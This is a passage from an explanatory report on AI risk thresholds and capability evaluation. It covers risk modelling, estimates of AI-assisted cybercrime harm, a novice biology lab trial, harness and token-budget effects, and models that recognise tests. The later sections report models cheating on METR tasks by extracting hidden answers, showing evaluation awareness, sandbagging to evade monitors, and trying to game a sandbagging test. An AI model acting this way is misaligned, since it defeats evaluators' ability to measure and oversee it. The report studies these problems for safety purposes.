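cooling fails: 1 − (1 − 0.0001) × (1 − 0.001) ≈ 0.0011

The power supply accounts for nearly all of the risk, so a third pump would hardly help.

An event tree runs forwards from a first mishap and branches at each safeguard. Suppose a large pipe breaks once in 1,000 years, the cooling then fails as above, and the containment building fails one time in ten after that:

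0.001 × 0.0011 × 0.1 ≈ 1.1 × 10^−7 a year

This is about once in nine million years, a figure that a regulator can compare with a limit.

For both trees, engineers use failure records for pumps, pipes and power supplies instead of a record of past meltdowns. Those failure records are much easier to get, but the resulting estimate can still be badly wrong. In 1978, a review group concluded that the Reactor Safety Study had greatly understated the uncertainty in its figures, although the group supported the method.

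*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) adapts both kinds of tree to AI. One of its event trees begins when a company releases a model that lacks sufficient safeguards and can create highly convincing phishing schemes. The tree then branches on whether criminals adapt the model, whether existing defences detect the attack, and whether the attack reaches critical national infrastructure. The result could be a minor disruption or a widespread power failure. A test of how well the model writes phishing messages would be only one input to an estimate of the harm.

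Where no data exist for a branch, Touzet and colleagues would ask experts for estimates, using a formal procedure that limits individual bias. They would enter each estimate as a range and run the calculation thousands of times with values drawn from those ranges (Monte Carlo simulation), which produces a spread of possible harms. They warn that people give too much weight to numbers that look precise, but argue that even an uncertain model can show which step most needs a safeguard or better data.

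### The arguments over risk thresholds for AI

Risk thresholds are set in terms of harm, which is what the public cares about. This is Koessler and colleagues' main argument for them, since a compute or capability threshold can single out a harmless model. Measuring harm in deaths or dollars could also let a company hold cyberattacks and biological weapons to the same standard. If it writes a separate capability threshold for each, it may accept far more danger in one field than in the other without noticing.

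Another argument for risk thresholds is that if a company chooses its limit in advance, it can't easily decide after seeing an estimate that the risk was acceptable all along, and it has committed to act on the result. A risk limit also lets the developer choose how to meet it, so regulators don't have to write today's safety measures into law while the technology is still changing.

The main argument against risk thresholds is that nobody can yet estimate AI risk reliably. There are few incidents to learn from, and researchers don't understand well why models fail. Companies know what their models can do, while governments know more about who might misuse them. People also use general-purpose models in so many ways that a developer can't foresee all the consequences, much less be held responsible for them. Koessler and colleagues reply that courts already limit which consequences a person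 is responsible for. A regulator could do the same, perhaps starting with single events that cause large-scale harm.

A fixed limit also gives a company a reason to produce a low estimate. Koessler and colleagues suggest having different assessors estimate different steps of the pathway, so that none of them controls the total. Another objection is that setting a limit requires someone to decide how much risk to accept, which involves putting a value on lives. Companies already make that decision whenever they release a model, without publishing a number. This is a good reply, but it supports publishing an estimate more than it supports relying on one.

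Koessler and colleagues recommend using risk thresholds mainly to set capability thresholds. For example, a company might first decide to add at most 0.1 percentage points to the yearly chance of a mass-casualty attack. It would then estimate how that chance rises as models give attackers better help, and find the level of help at which the increase reaches 0.1 points. Finally, it would require stronger safeguards at that level and test how much help each new model gives.

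The limit in this example is on marginal risk, the risk a model adds to a chosen baseline. Koessler and colleagues would state this risk as an absolute increase, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks means far more deaths than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. Choosing the baseline is also difficult, because the tools already available keep improving.

### Putting a figure on AI-assisted cybercrime

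The second step, from harm to a level of capability, is the one that most resembles a dose-response curve. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, try to work it out. They divide a danger into pathways, such as phishing or ransomware, and calculate:

harm from a pathway = attempts a year × chance of success × harm per success

added harm = total for all pathways with AI − total without AI

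harm for a form of release = added harm × exposure factor

The exposure factor is 1 for a model that anyone can use through a public interface. It is lower if the developer restricts access, and higher if the developer publishes the weights.

Their example is a model as capable as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026. For the baseline, they use Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti's estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. They divide this total among ten pathways, four of which are shown here.

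| Pathway | Attempts a year without AI | Extra attempts with AI | Success rate of extra attempts | Harm per success | Added harm a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing and account takeover | 80 million | 16 million | 12% | $10,000 | $19.2 billion |
| Email fraud against businesses | 2 million | 300,000 | 20% | $250,000 | $15 billion |
| Ransomware against large companies | 50,000 | 5,000 | 60% | $4 million | $12 billion |
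| Disruption of critical infrastructure | 60 | 1.2 | 0.2% | $3 billion | $7 million |

All ten pathways together come to $67.9 billion a year if the model is publicly available. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge that they assumed the number of extra attempts and most of the success rates, and that they adjusted the baseline rows to add up to $500 billion.

The 60% for ransomware does come from a test, in which Mythos Preview completed a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network in 6 of 10 tries. But that doesn't establish how often it would succeed against a real company. Elsewhere in the paper, Anterola and colleagues multiply the probabilities of success at each stage of a ransomware attack and get 8.4%. They also use the 60% for a second pathway, data theft. If they used 8.4% for both, the two pathways would add about $2.5 billion a year rather than $18 billion.

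Two other choices affect the total, the first lowering it and the second raising it. The calculation counts only extra attempts, as if AI did nothing for criminals who would have attacked anyway. If the success rate of existing phishing attempts also rose from 10% to 12%, that pathway would add $35.2 billion instead of $19.2 billion. The calculation also leaves out defenders' use of AI, which may be most effective against phishing and other common attacks.

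Anterola and colleagues stand by one conclusion, that public access to such a model would add more than $1 billion of harm a year. They take the $1 billion figure from California's SB 53, which uses it for the damage from a single incident, so it is only a rough reference for a yearly total. Even with a $100 billion baseline, their estimate of the added harm is $13.6 billion. With the central baseline of $500 billion, the estimate would have to be 68 times too high for the true figure to be below $1 billion. But $1 billion is only 0.2% of that baseline, and almost any tool that criminals find slightly useful might add more harm than that.

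The resulting dose-response curve is oddly flat. By Anterola and colleagues' figures, a model that never completed the simulated attack would still add about $49.9 billion a year in harm, while one that completed it in 2 of 10 tries, as OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did, would add $55.9 billion. Almost three-quarters of the estimated harm is present when the measured ability is zero. This harm comes mostly from phishing, fraud and other common crimes, whose rates don't depend on the test.

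The form of release makes a much bigger difference. Publishing the weights would double the harm to $135.8 billion, safety filters would reduce it to $39.3 billion, and limiting access to vetted customers would reduce it to $0.32 billion. The exposure factors behind these estimates are also assumptions. To get harm below $1 billion, safeguards would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of the public level, which Anterola and colleagues offer as a target for auditors to check.

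Anterola and colleagues propose requiring developers to strengthen their safeguards once a model completes the simulated attack at all under fixed test conditions. This is a capability threshold, as Koessler and colleagues recommend, but its level doesn't depend on any of the dollar estimates of harm. Anterola and colleagues chose it because no model before 2026 had completed the attack. A company that wanted to derive the level from an acceptable amount of harm would still have to work out how.

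### Small errors in a long chain

Biological attacks require many steps, and small errors in estimating each step can make a large difference to the total. Take an attack with five stages, where each figure is the chance of passing a stage after passing the earlier ones:

50% at each stage: 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 3.1%

60% at each stage: 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 7.8%

If experts estimated 50% at every stage when the truth was 60%, each estimate would be fairly close, but they would still understate the overall chance by a factor of 2.5. If they knew only that each stage's probability was between 40% and 60%, the overall chance could be from 1.0% to 7.8%.

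The chance of completing every stage also depends on whether the same people tend to pass each one. Suppose half of all teams are skilled and pass each stage 90% of the time, while the rest pass each stage 10% of the time. The average chance of passing any one stage is 50%, but about 30% of teams complete all five stages. An analyst who multiplied the averages would get 3.1%. Anterola and colleagues avoid this error in their biological model by estimating the chance of passing each stage for a given type of attacker who has already passed the earlier ones. Jackson and colleagues report that most current risk models assume their inputs are independent, usually without good reason. Checking the assumption takes work because a model with ten inputs has 45 pairs to consider.

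Anterola and colleagues divide a biological attack into six stages, from planning to avoiding detection. If attackers pass one stage only 1% of the time, the whole attack can't succeed more often than that, however good the advice they get on the other stages. So far, AI has helped most with information, while several of the stages require materials or practical skill. But attackers can pass some stages by more than one route, which weakens this limit. Two independent routes that each work 30% of the time give attackers a 51% chance of passing the stage if they can try both. Anterola and colleagues also expect laboratory automation and biological design software to make the hard stages easier.

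They propose no numerical threshold for biology. Police reports, surveys and insurance claims provide some evidence of how often cyberattacks happen and what they cost. Sophisticated biological attacks have almost never been attempted, and their casualties are hypothetical. Experts can estimate a figure for every stage, but no one can check the total against actual attacks.

Biology also has no equivalent of the simulated corporate network. According to Anterola and colleagues, no single biological test covers the whole pathway, has been independently validated and is still hard enough to tell new models apart. They can only describe a possible future threshold, which might require stronger safeguards when a model doubled an attacker's estimated chance of success, provided that the increase came from the stages that currently hold attackers back.

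They don't estimate harm from AI that automates AI research, because nobody can yet trace how it would lead to harm. Instead, they propose a threshold of AI progress at five times the earlier rate, sustained for at least three months. They put the rate for Mythos Preview at about 2.7 times the earlier trend.

### An experiment with novices in a laboratory

Researchers can measure some of the missing numbers by giving people a model and watching them work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) is the closest AI equivalent of the rat study. In the summer of 2025, the researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the models' safety classifiers switched off.

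The participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. They worked alone, without written protocols, and had to find out which materials they needed. The three core tasks were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus.

Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). So few people succeeded that the trial was too small to show much about any difference between the groups. By a rough calculation, researchers would need about 250 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6%.

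The results for the separate tasks are more informative. People with models had higher success rates in four of the five tasks. The clearest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% of people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without, but even that difference could plausibly be due to chance (P = 0.059). Hong and colleagues also broke four of the tasks into 22 steps, and at 21 of these, a larger share of the group with models had reached the step.

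They then combined the results in a statistical model, which they hadn't planned to do before the trial. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62, so AI may have reduced the chance of success by about a quarter, more than doubled it, or had an effect in between. For completing the whole core sequence, the estimate was 1.32. An analyst who had only the figure for a typical task and multiplied it across three tasks would have got 2.9, overestimating the effect on the sequence.

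Participants' conversations with the models suggest why the benefit was small. The models gave usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but for the DNA task they often supplied wrong sequences and recommended wrong materials. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

The same kind of help looks much more powerful in tasks done on a screen. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet, with an interval of 2.63 to 6.87. "Uplift" means improvement over what people can do with other resources. The two studies' figures aren't directly comparable because their tasks and measures differed. Still, a regulator who used the screen-based figure to predict success in a laboratory could be far off.

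The laboratory trial can't show how uplift changes as models improve because, in toxicological terms, it had only a control group and one dose, and a dose-response curve needs several doses. Models have since improved on the written tests. Anterola and colleagues report that scores on a virology test rose from about 35% for Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, to about 52% for GPT-5.5 in April 2026. Experts score about 22%. Nobody knows how much those 17 extra points would help a novice in a laboratory. They might help little, since models were already outscoring experts on the test when the trial took place. But if newer models recommend the right materials, they may remove the obstacle that stopped people at the DNA task.

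The upper limit of 2.62 therefore applies only to novices who worked alone for eight weeks with models from mid-2025, not to trained teams or to anyone using later models. Repeating the trial with each new generation of models would start to produce a curve, but each result would arrive after newer models had come out.

### Was nuclear power any easier?

Some risk specialists doubt that more trials would be enough. Fault trees assume that engineers can identify in advance most of the ways a system might fail, and the total risk estimate leaves out any route to disaster they miss. Jackson and colleagues argue that the method suits a reactor, which has known components and operating conditions, much better than a general-purpose model. People use such a model in open-ended settings, its mistakes can look like correct answers, and nobody can fully trace how it reached them.

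A related complaint is the shortage of data. In MIRI's *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research*, a former ExxonMobil risk assessor writes that industrial engineers usually have years or decades of records and detailed models of how accidents happen, while AI companies have benchmarks.

Experts discussed the same objections at the AI Action Summit in 2025, where the UK AI Security Institute and the OECD brought together people from nuclear power, aviation and AI. According to the OECD's account, some participants said that AI was too new, too changeable and too general for limits like aviation's one in a billion, and that there was little data on past incidents. Others replied that nuclear power was also new when people first discussed thresholds for it.

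The reply addresses the problem of missing data better than the problem of open-endedness. The Reactor Safety Study didn't need a long history of meltdowns because engineers had records for the parts. Cybercrime analysts have similar records in reports of fraud and ransomware, although Jackson and colleagues note that these seldom show whether the attacker used AI. Analysts of biological attacks have much less data of this kind.

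A fault tree starts from one chosen harm, so analysts don't have to list everything a general-purpose model can do. They only need to list the routes to that harm, and specialists have studied many of the routes to cyberattacks and biological weapons for decades. The method works less well for harm a model might cause on its own, because nobody has a comparable list of routes. Even for misuse, the probabilities can shift because attackers, unlike pumps and other equipment, change their methods when a safeguard stops them.

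An estimate based on an incomplete list of routes to harm can still be useful. If the risk from the listed routes already exceeds the limit, the missing ones would only add to it, so the developer needs stronger safeguards. An estimate below the limit is harder to rely on, because a missing route could put the total above it.

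## Why measured capability depends on how hard the evaluators try

Tests of a model's abilities supply some of the inputs to a risk estimate, and their results are similarly lopsided. A model that breaks into a test network has shown that it can, but one that fails may be incapable or may have been given poor instructions, too little time or the wrong software. Evaluators call the work of getting a model to show its full ability "elicitation". The elicitation gap is the difference between the ability a test showed and the ability that someone could draw out.

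Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue that evaluations can therefore put only a lower bound on ability:

measured ability = best result with the methods tried ≤ best result with any method

One example is a set of exercises in which a model has to exploit a common software flaw, the buffer overflow. In the first published results, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of the flaws. Another team then ran the same model with different surrounding software, and it exploited 71% on a single attempt and 100% with several attempts. After the first test, a developer with a threshold of 50% would have reported that the model was far below it.

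Barnett and Thiergart say that a failed test is not, on its own, strong evidence that a model lacks an ability. Their argument is much stronger for models close to a threshold, where developers most need to know what the model can do, but it seems too sweeping for weak models. If a model fails by a wide margin whatever the evaluators try, it probably can't do the task. For example, nobody expects better prompts to get a working cyberattack out of GPT-2, a 2019 model that struggled to keep a story coherent for a page.

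### Software, budgets and attempts

Evaluators usually test a model inside a program, called a scaffold or harness, that gives the model the task, executes the model's tool calls and determines what input it receives next.

*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) compared three scaffolds on 139 tasks that required web browsing, file reading and several steps of reasoning. The first had the model alternate between thinking and acting, the second divided the work among a planner, an actor and a reviewer, and the third had the model write a full plan before using any tools. On the harder tasks, Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy differed by 28 percentage points between the best and worst scaffolds. That figure excludes runs affected by a software fault, and counting them as failures reduces the difference to 14 points. The first scaffold also had different tools, which may explain part of the gap.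 For GPT-5.5, the difference was only 6 points.

Starace had predicted that more capable models would depend less on the scaffold, but on the harder tasks, the most capable of the three Anthropic models gained the most from a structured scaffold. Evaluators therefore can't assume that the scaffold will matter less as models improve. Starace also cites earlier work in which Claude Sonnet 3.5 solved 33% of a set of software problems with little elicitation effort and 62.2% with a lot.

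The effort is expensive, so evaluators limit it. In its original time-horizon work, METR spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning scaffolds for two of the models it tested and less on the others, according to Starace. METR treats its published figures as reasonable lower bounds.

Evaluators also limit how many tokens a model may use on a task. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) raised those limits for six models on five benchmarks. They used simple methods, so a determined team might get higher scores.

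| Benchmark | Usual budget (top of range), in tokens | Larger budget | Average gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions in many subjects) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (tasks on a computer's command line) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
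| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The two software benchmarks already had large token budgets, which may be why increasing them made little difference. The FrontierMath figure is based on only 12 problems, and its reported spread of ±11.0 points is almost as large as the gain.

The cybersecurity results matter more for thresholds. McFadyen and colleagues also drew on tests of ten models on 71 hacking exercises. All ten models were still improving when they reached the cap of 50 million tokens, so the tests didn't establish their limits. On a simulated attack with 32 milestones, three of five models were still improving at 100 million tokens. Anterola and colleagues propose a single completed attack as the threshold. Whether a model crossed it could therefore depend on the token cap used in the test.

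The same cap can also affect models very differently. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) reports that, on another set of hacking exercises, letting models continue past a cap of $0.80 per task raised Claude Opus 4.8's success rate by 18.8 points and DeepSeek v4 Flash's by 10.3. GPT-5.5 gained only 2.6 points, because it had solved most of its tasks for less than $0.80.

Extra attempts raised scores on all five of the main benchmarks that McFadyen and colleagues used. On Humanity's Last Exam, letting models submit more than one answer added 25.2 points if the software told them whether each answer was right, and 9.3 if it didn't. These figures count a question as solved if any of the answers was correct, so they overstate the benefit to a user who can't recognise the right one. A hacker can usually see at once whether a break-in worked, while someone trying to grow a virus may wait days to find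 out.

Adding computing power eventually brings smaller improvements. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) tested four AI agents, systems that work through a task in many steps, with limits from 100,000 to 100 million tokens. All four kept improving, but beyond a certain point each tenfold increase in tokens helped less than the one before, and dividing the tokens among several separate runs worked better than using them in one long run. These diminishing returns limit attackers as well as evaluators. If a model's score has stopped rising, the evaluators have some reason to stop, though they have found the limit of only one way of using the tokens. McFadyen and colleagues recommend publishing the whole curve of performance against computing power instead of a single score.

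Further training can change the result too. Barnett and Thiergart note that improvements made after a model's main training have let it perform as well as much larger systems. Training can also remove refusals. When a model refuses to answer a question about viruses, evaluators learn about its safeguards but not its knowledge. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, tells developers to distinguish the two in its guidance, *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025).

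Under the same guidance, a developer may infer that a new model is safe if it scores consistently lower on biology benchmarks than an older model the developer judged safe to release. This shortcut avoids the need for an upper bound, but it assumes that the elicitation gap is about the same for both models. McFadyen and colleagues found that tests with a fixed budget can increasingly understate ability as models advance. Testing on a small budget could therefore understate the new model's ability more than the older one's.

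### GPT-6 Astra's two scores

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar turn-based games that come without instructions, so a model must work out the rules and the goal by playing. Human testers could solve all of the games. In September 2026, ARC Prize, the foundation behind the benchmark, published *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, which reports results with two harnesses. The model's best score was 62.7% with one and 99.9% with the other.

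With the Standard harness, the model could carry forward only the notes it chose to write. The Provider Adapter harness also preserved the model's private reasoning from one request to the next and condensed conversations that grew too long.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
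| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

An evaluator who used only the Standard harness would have concluded that Astra needs a lot of reasoning to play these games, but with the other harness, reasoning effort made almost no difference. The higher score also cost less to achieve, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

OpenAI had already complained about the Standard harness's predecessor. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) describes GPT-5.6 Sol working out each game again after every move, because the harness threw away its earlier reasoning. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed old messages instead, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but it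 uses those settings in its own products, so its customers would be getting the stronger version.

ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of score because it thinks they measure different things. The Standard harness runs every company's model the same way, which makes comparisons fair. The Provider Adapter harness shows what a model can do with the features its developer built for it. Many readers mixed the two up. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, the most widely shared comparison set Astra's 99.9% against GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, a Standard harness score. TNW had also published this comparison.

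For a capability threshold, 99.9% is the more relevant figure, since a user who wants to cause harm will choose the better software. A gap this large may be unusual, because success at these games depends heavily on remembering earlier moves and the Standard harness makes that difficult. But with a threshold at 80%, the model would have been above it with one harness and below it with the other on the same day. *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that a claim about a model's capabilities is really about a test configuration if it leaves out how the evaluators elicited them.

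### Three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

A lower bound also depends on the successes being genuine. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol and found that the model often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. In another, it packed code into its intermediate submissions to reveal what the hidden tests contained. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had previously tested with the same kind of harness.

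| How METR scored the cheating | Time horizon at 50% success | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual practice | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest. The upper end of the middle interval is 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work.

None of the three treatments is clearly right. Scoring every theft as a failure can make the estimate too low, because a model that steals the answer might also have been able to work it out. Scoring thefts as successes credits the model with, say, two weeks of engineering it never did. Leaving out those runs removed all the data for several of the long tasks that are most useful to METR for measuring a capable model. The thefts are still evidence of skill at finding weaknesses in software, which a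 cybersecurity evaluator would want to know about.

METR considers none of the figures a robust measurement. It still judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond other leading models in software and research tasks, and that it would not enable fully automated AI research. That judgement may well be correct, but METR relied on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on benchmark scores shared by OpenAI, and the test designed to inform the judgement contributed little. OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve METR's post, though METR says their review didn't change its conclusions.

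### What a run of failures can rule out

Even with perfect elicitation, a small number of failures proves little. Suppose a model has probability p of completing an attack on each attempt, and evaluators make n independent attempts. The chance that they see no success is:

(1 − p)^n

To find the 95% upper bound, they look for the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

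The approximation works for larger n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians know it as the rule of three.

| Attempts, all failures | 3/n | Exact 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 60% | 45% |
| 10 | 30% | 26% |
| 30 | 10% | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3% | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1% | 1.0% |

McFadyen and colleagues ran each model five times per task under each set of conditions. A model that fails all five times could still have a success rate of 45%. Ruling out a rate above 1% takes about 300 attempts, which would use 30 billion tokens at 100 million per attempt. Even a 1% success rate may be too high if an attacker can fail without consequences, because 100 independent attempts would give about a 63% chance of at least one success.

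The calculation also assumes that the test attempts resemble real attacks. A model that fails three hundred times against one simulated network may still succeed against a network with different weaknesses. Barnett and Thiergart make the same point about benchmarks. If a model correctly answers 60% of a set of cybersecurity questions, evaluators can expect it to score about 60% on similar questions from the same source, but they can't assume the same success rate in real attacks, which don't come from that source.

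The bound's main limitation is that it applies only to the elicitation the evaluators used. If the first testers of GPT-4 Turbo had tried 100,000 buffer overflows, they would have measured its 5% success rate very precisely and still missed the 71%. More attempts reduce the statistical uncertainty but don't narrow the elicitation gap, and no formula gives the probability that someone will find a better method next month.

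### Models that recognise a test

Evaluators face another problem if a model changes its behavior because it is being tested. In the earlier examples, the model was trying to succeed, even if it sometimes cheated. Bengio and colleagues report that models now distinguish more often between tests and real use, and warn that dangerous capabilities could therefore go undetected before release.

Researchers usually measure this "evaluation awareness" by reading the reasoning that a model writes before it answers. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, did this for Astra in six settings designed to reveal deception or sabotage. At the second-highest level of reasoning effort, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5. At the highest level, Astra's rate was 50.6%. Because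 of this awareness and because it had only three days for its tests, Apollo said that the low rates of misbehaviour it observed were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment in either direction.

A model may recognise a test without writing that down, so these rates could be too low. Anthropic found significantly more written evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 5 than in earlier models. However, recognising a test doesn't necessarily change what a model does. In its assessment of Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic reported signs of awareness and of reasoning about how answers would be graded, but thought they had only modest effects on behaviour.

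A more direct experiment is to suppress the model's awareness that it is being tested. Anthropic did this with Claude Opus 4.6 by inhibiting the patterns inside the model that represent this awareness. According to a passage quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Claude Opus 4.6*, the model then became modestly more willing to follow harmful instructions and help with misuse, with little change on other tests. The ordinary tests may therefore have made the model look somewhat safer than it would be in use. Alternatively, considering whether a request is a test may help the model recognise suspicious requests, including those from real users. In that case, the experiment removed a protection that normally works.

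These experiments mostly concern how a model tends to behave. A capability threshold is more vulnerable to sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse than it can. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that GPT-6 Astra could sandbag undetected when testers pushed it to evade the monitors. OpenAI stresses that this evidence comes largely from tests with such instructions. The tests show that Astra can hide its ability, but not that it does so unprompted.

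To game a test, a model also has to know what the test measures. Forkast describes a sandbagging test by Apollo that a model tried to game. In about 70% of the samples where it tried, the model was completely wrong about what Apollo was measuring, so its strategy didn't work. Evaluators can't count on more capable models to make such mistakes.

Psychologists can detect faked memory loss with multiple-choice questions. Someone who remembers nothing should score about what guessing would give, which is 25 on 100 questions with four options each. Fewer than one guesser in a thousand would score 10 or lower, so a person who does has probably recognised the right answers and avoided them. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) applied this idea to small language models told to underperform. The models tended to favour particular answer positions instead of avoiding the correct answers. If the correct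 answers are spread evenly across positions, a model that always picks the first option scores 25, about the same as one that knows nothing.

Some researchers propose countering sandbagging by training the model further on correct solutions until it shows what it can do. Barnett and Thiergart think this might work for tasks such as exploiting known software flaws, where people can supply the solutions. It can't work for a kind of attack that no human has thought of, because there are no solutions to train on.

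### Laboratory rats and Volkswagen's diesel cars

Toxicologists also get different answers depending on how they test. Killing a hamster takes roughly a thousand times as much of the most toxic dioxin as killing a guinea pig. People absorb very little of the liquid mercury they swallow, but about 80% of the mercury vapour they breathe in. By the rule of three, if none of 50 rats develops a tumour, the true rate could still be about 6%, which would be unacceptably high in a human population.

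Toxicologists responded partly by standardising their tests. Official guidelines specify details such as the number of animals, the length of the study and how the animals receive the substance, so that laboratories can compare results. Toxicologists also make harm easier to see by using the most sensitive relevant species and, as in the Quinoline Yellow study, giving doses far above what people consume. At a high dose, an effect that is rare in people may become common enough to show up in 50 rats.

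AI evaluators have copied both practices. ARC Prize's Standard harness is a fixed protocol, and the Frontier Model Forum recommends consistent prompts when developers compare models. The closest thing to a high dose is a test with more help than a likely attacker would have, such as a very large token budget, special training or a version of the model without safeguards. OpenAI gave METR what it called a "railfree" version of GPT-5.6 Sol, alongside the final one. A model's failure under these conditions is much more informative than a failure under ordinary ones. Barnett and Thiergart accept that evaluators could in principle assess misuse this way, provided they find more of a model's dangerous abilities than attackers do and nobody steals the model.

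Testing at high doses works in toxicology because more of a substance generally does more harm, and because testers can stop at the largest dose the animals can tolerate. AI evaluators know of no comparable limit, since they can always double the token budget again or hire another engineer to improve the scaffold. A safety margin could allow for what they missed, but to set one they would need some idea of how much that was. Testing at such extremes can also produce false alarms, as the high-dose rat studies of Red No. 3 may have done. Similarly, a model that succeeds only after 30 billion tokens may not be much use to a criminal.

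Car regulators, unlike toxicologists testing a dye, have had to deal with products that can detect when they are being tested. In September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of installing software in its diesel cars that detected official emissions tests from signs such as the position of the steering wheel. The software turned the pollution controls fully on during a test, but on the road the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen admitted that about 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

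Researchers at West Virginia University first found the discrepancy by driving diesel cars on ordinary roads with portable measuring equipment. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the US limit. The European Union was already preparing its own road tests, and made them part of the approval of new car models from 2017. Regulators have therefore dealt with products that behave differently under test before, and found a fairly good remedy. But Volkswagen's engineers had written the software deliberately, so investigators could look for the code and prosecutors could charge the people responsible. A language model can learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it, and researchers can't yet read its parameters the way they read a program.

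The nearest AI equivalent to a road test is giving a new model real work. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI took 54,218 tasks its staff had given its coding assistant, kept each conversation up to the last step, and had Astra continue from there. Another model simulated the software tools' responses. OpenAI then showed a third model pairs of records, one genuine and one from Astra, and asked it to pick the genuine one. It chose Astra's 42.6% of the time, fairly close to the 50% expected if the two were indistinguishable. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of the replayed tasks, far less than in Apollo's tests, although the two organisations may have counted this differently. The rate in the original conversations, which came from several models, was 0.76%.

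Replayed tasks are useful for studying how a model behaves in everyday work, and OpenAI used them to look for misbehaviour such as deleting data without permission. They are much less useful for measuring dangerous abilities, because OpenAI's staff don't normally ask a coding assistant for help with harmful tasks such as attacking a power grid. Car regulators can observe the ordinary driving they care about on any road, but evaluators of dangerous abilities want to know what a model would do for a rare and determined user. They therefore have to stage the situation, and the model may detect that it is staged.

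## How fast model turnover outdates a threshold

Even the results of a perfect test apply only to the model that evaluators tested, and the developer may have a better one within months. Chemical regulators also work slowly, but the chemical stays the same during their review.

### How long limits take to change

In March 2018, attackers in the English city of Salisbury used a Novichok, one of a family of nerve agents that Soviet scientists had developed decades earlier. None of these agents was on the Chemical Weapons Convention's schedules. The United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding some of them that October, members agreed in November 2019, and the change took effect in June 2020. It was the first addition to the schedules since the convention came into force in 1997.

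Food limits can take longer to change. The old European limit for Quinoline Yellow stood for over 20 years. EFSA published a stricter one in November 2009, but the matching limits on concentrations in food applied only from June 2013.

European negotiators agreed on the AI Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP in December 2023, and it was still in force in September 2026. The Commission can amend the threshold without a new law, but Parliament and the Council then have three months to object, or six if either asks for more time.

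Estimates of AI's pace over such periods differ a lot. In 2025, METR found that the time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and about every four months in the most recent part of the data. According to CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, the UK AI Security Institute reported in May 2026 that the length of cyber tasks models can complete alone was doubling every few months. The choice between four and seven months matters more the longer a regulator takes:

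| Period | Months | Growth in task length, doubling every 7 months | Growth, doubling every 4 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novichok agents, from proposal to effect | 20 | 7-fold | 32-fold |
| EU compute line, from agreement to September 2026 | 33 | 26-fold | 304-fold |
| Quinoline Yellow, from new limit to new concentrations | 43 | 71-fold | 1,722-fold |

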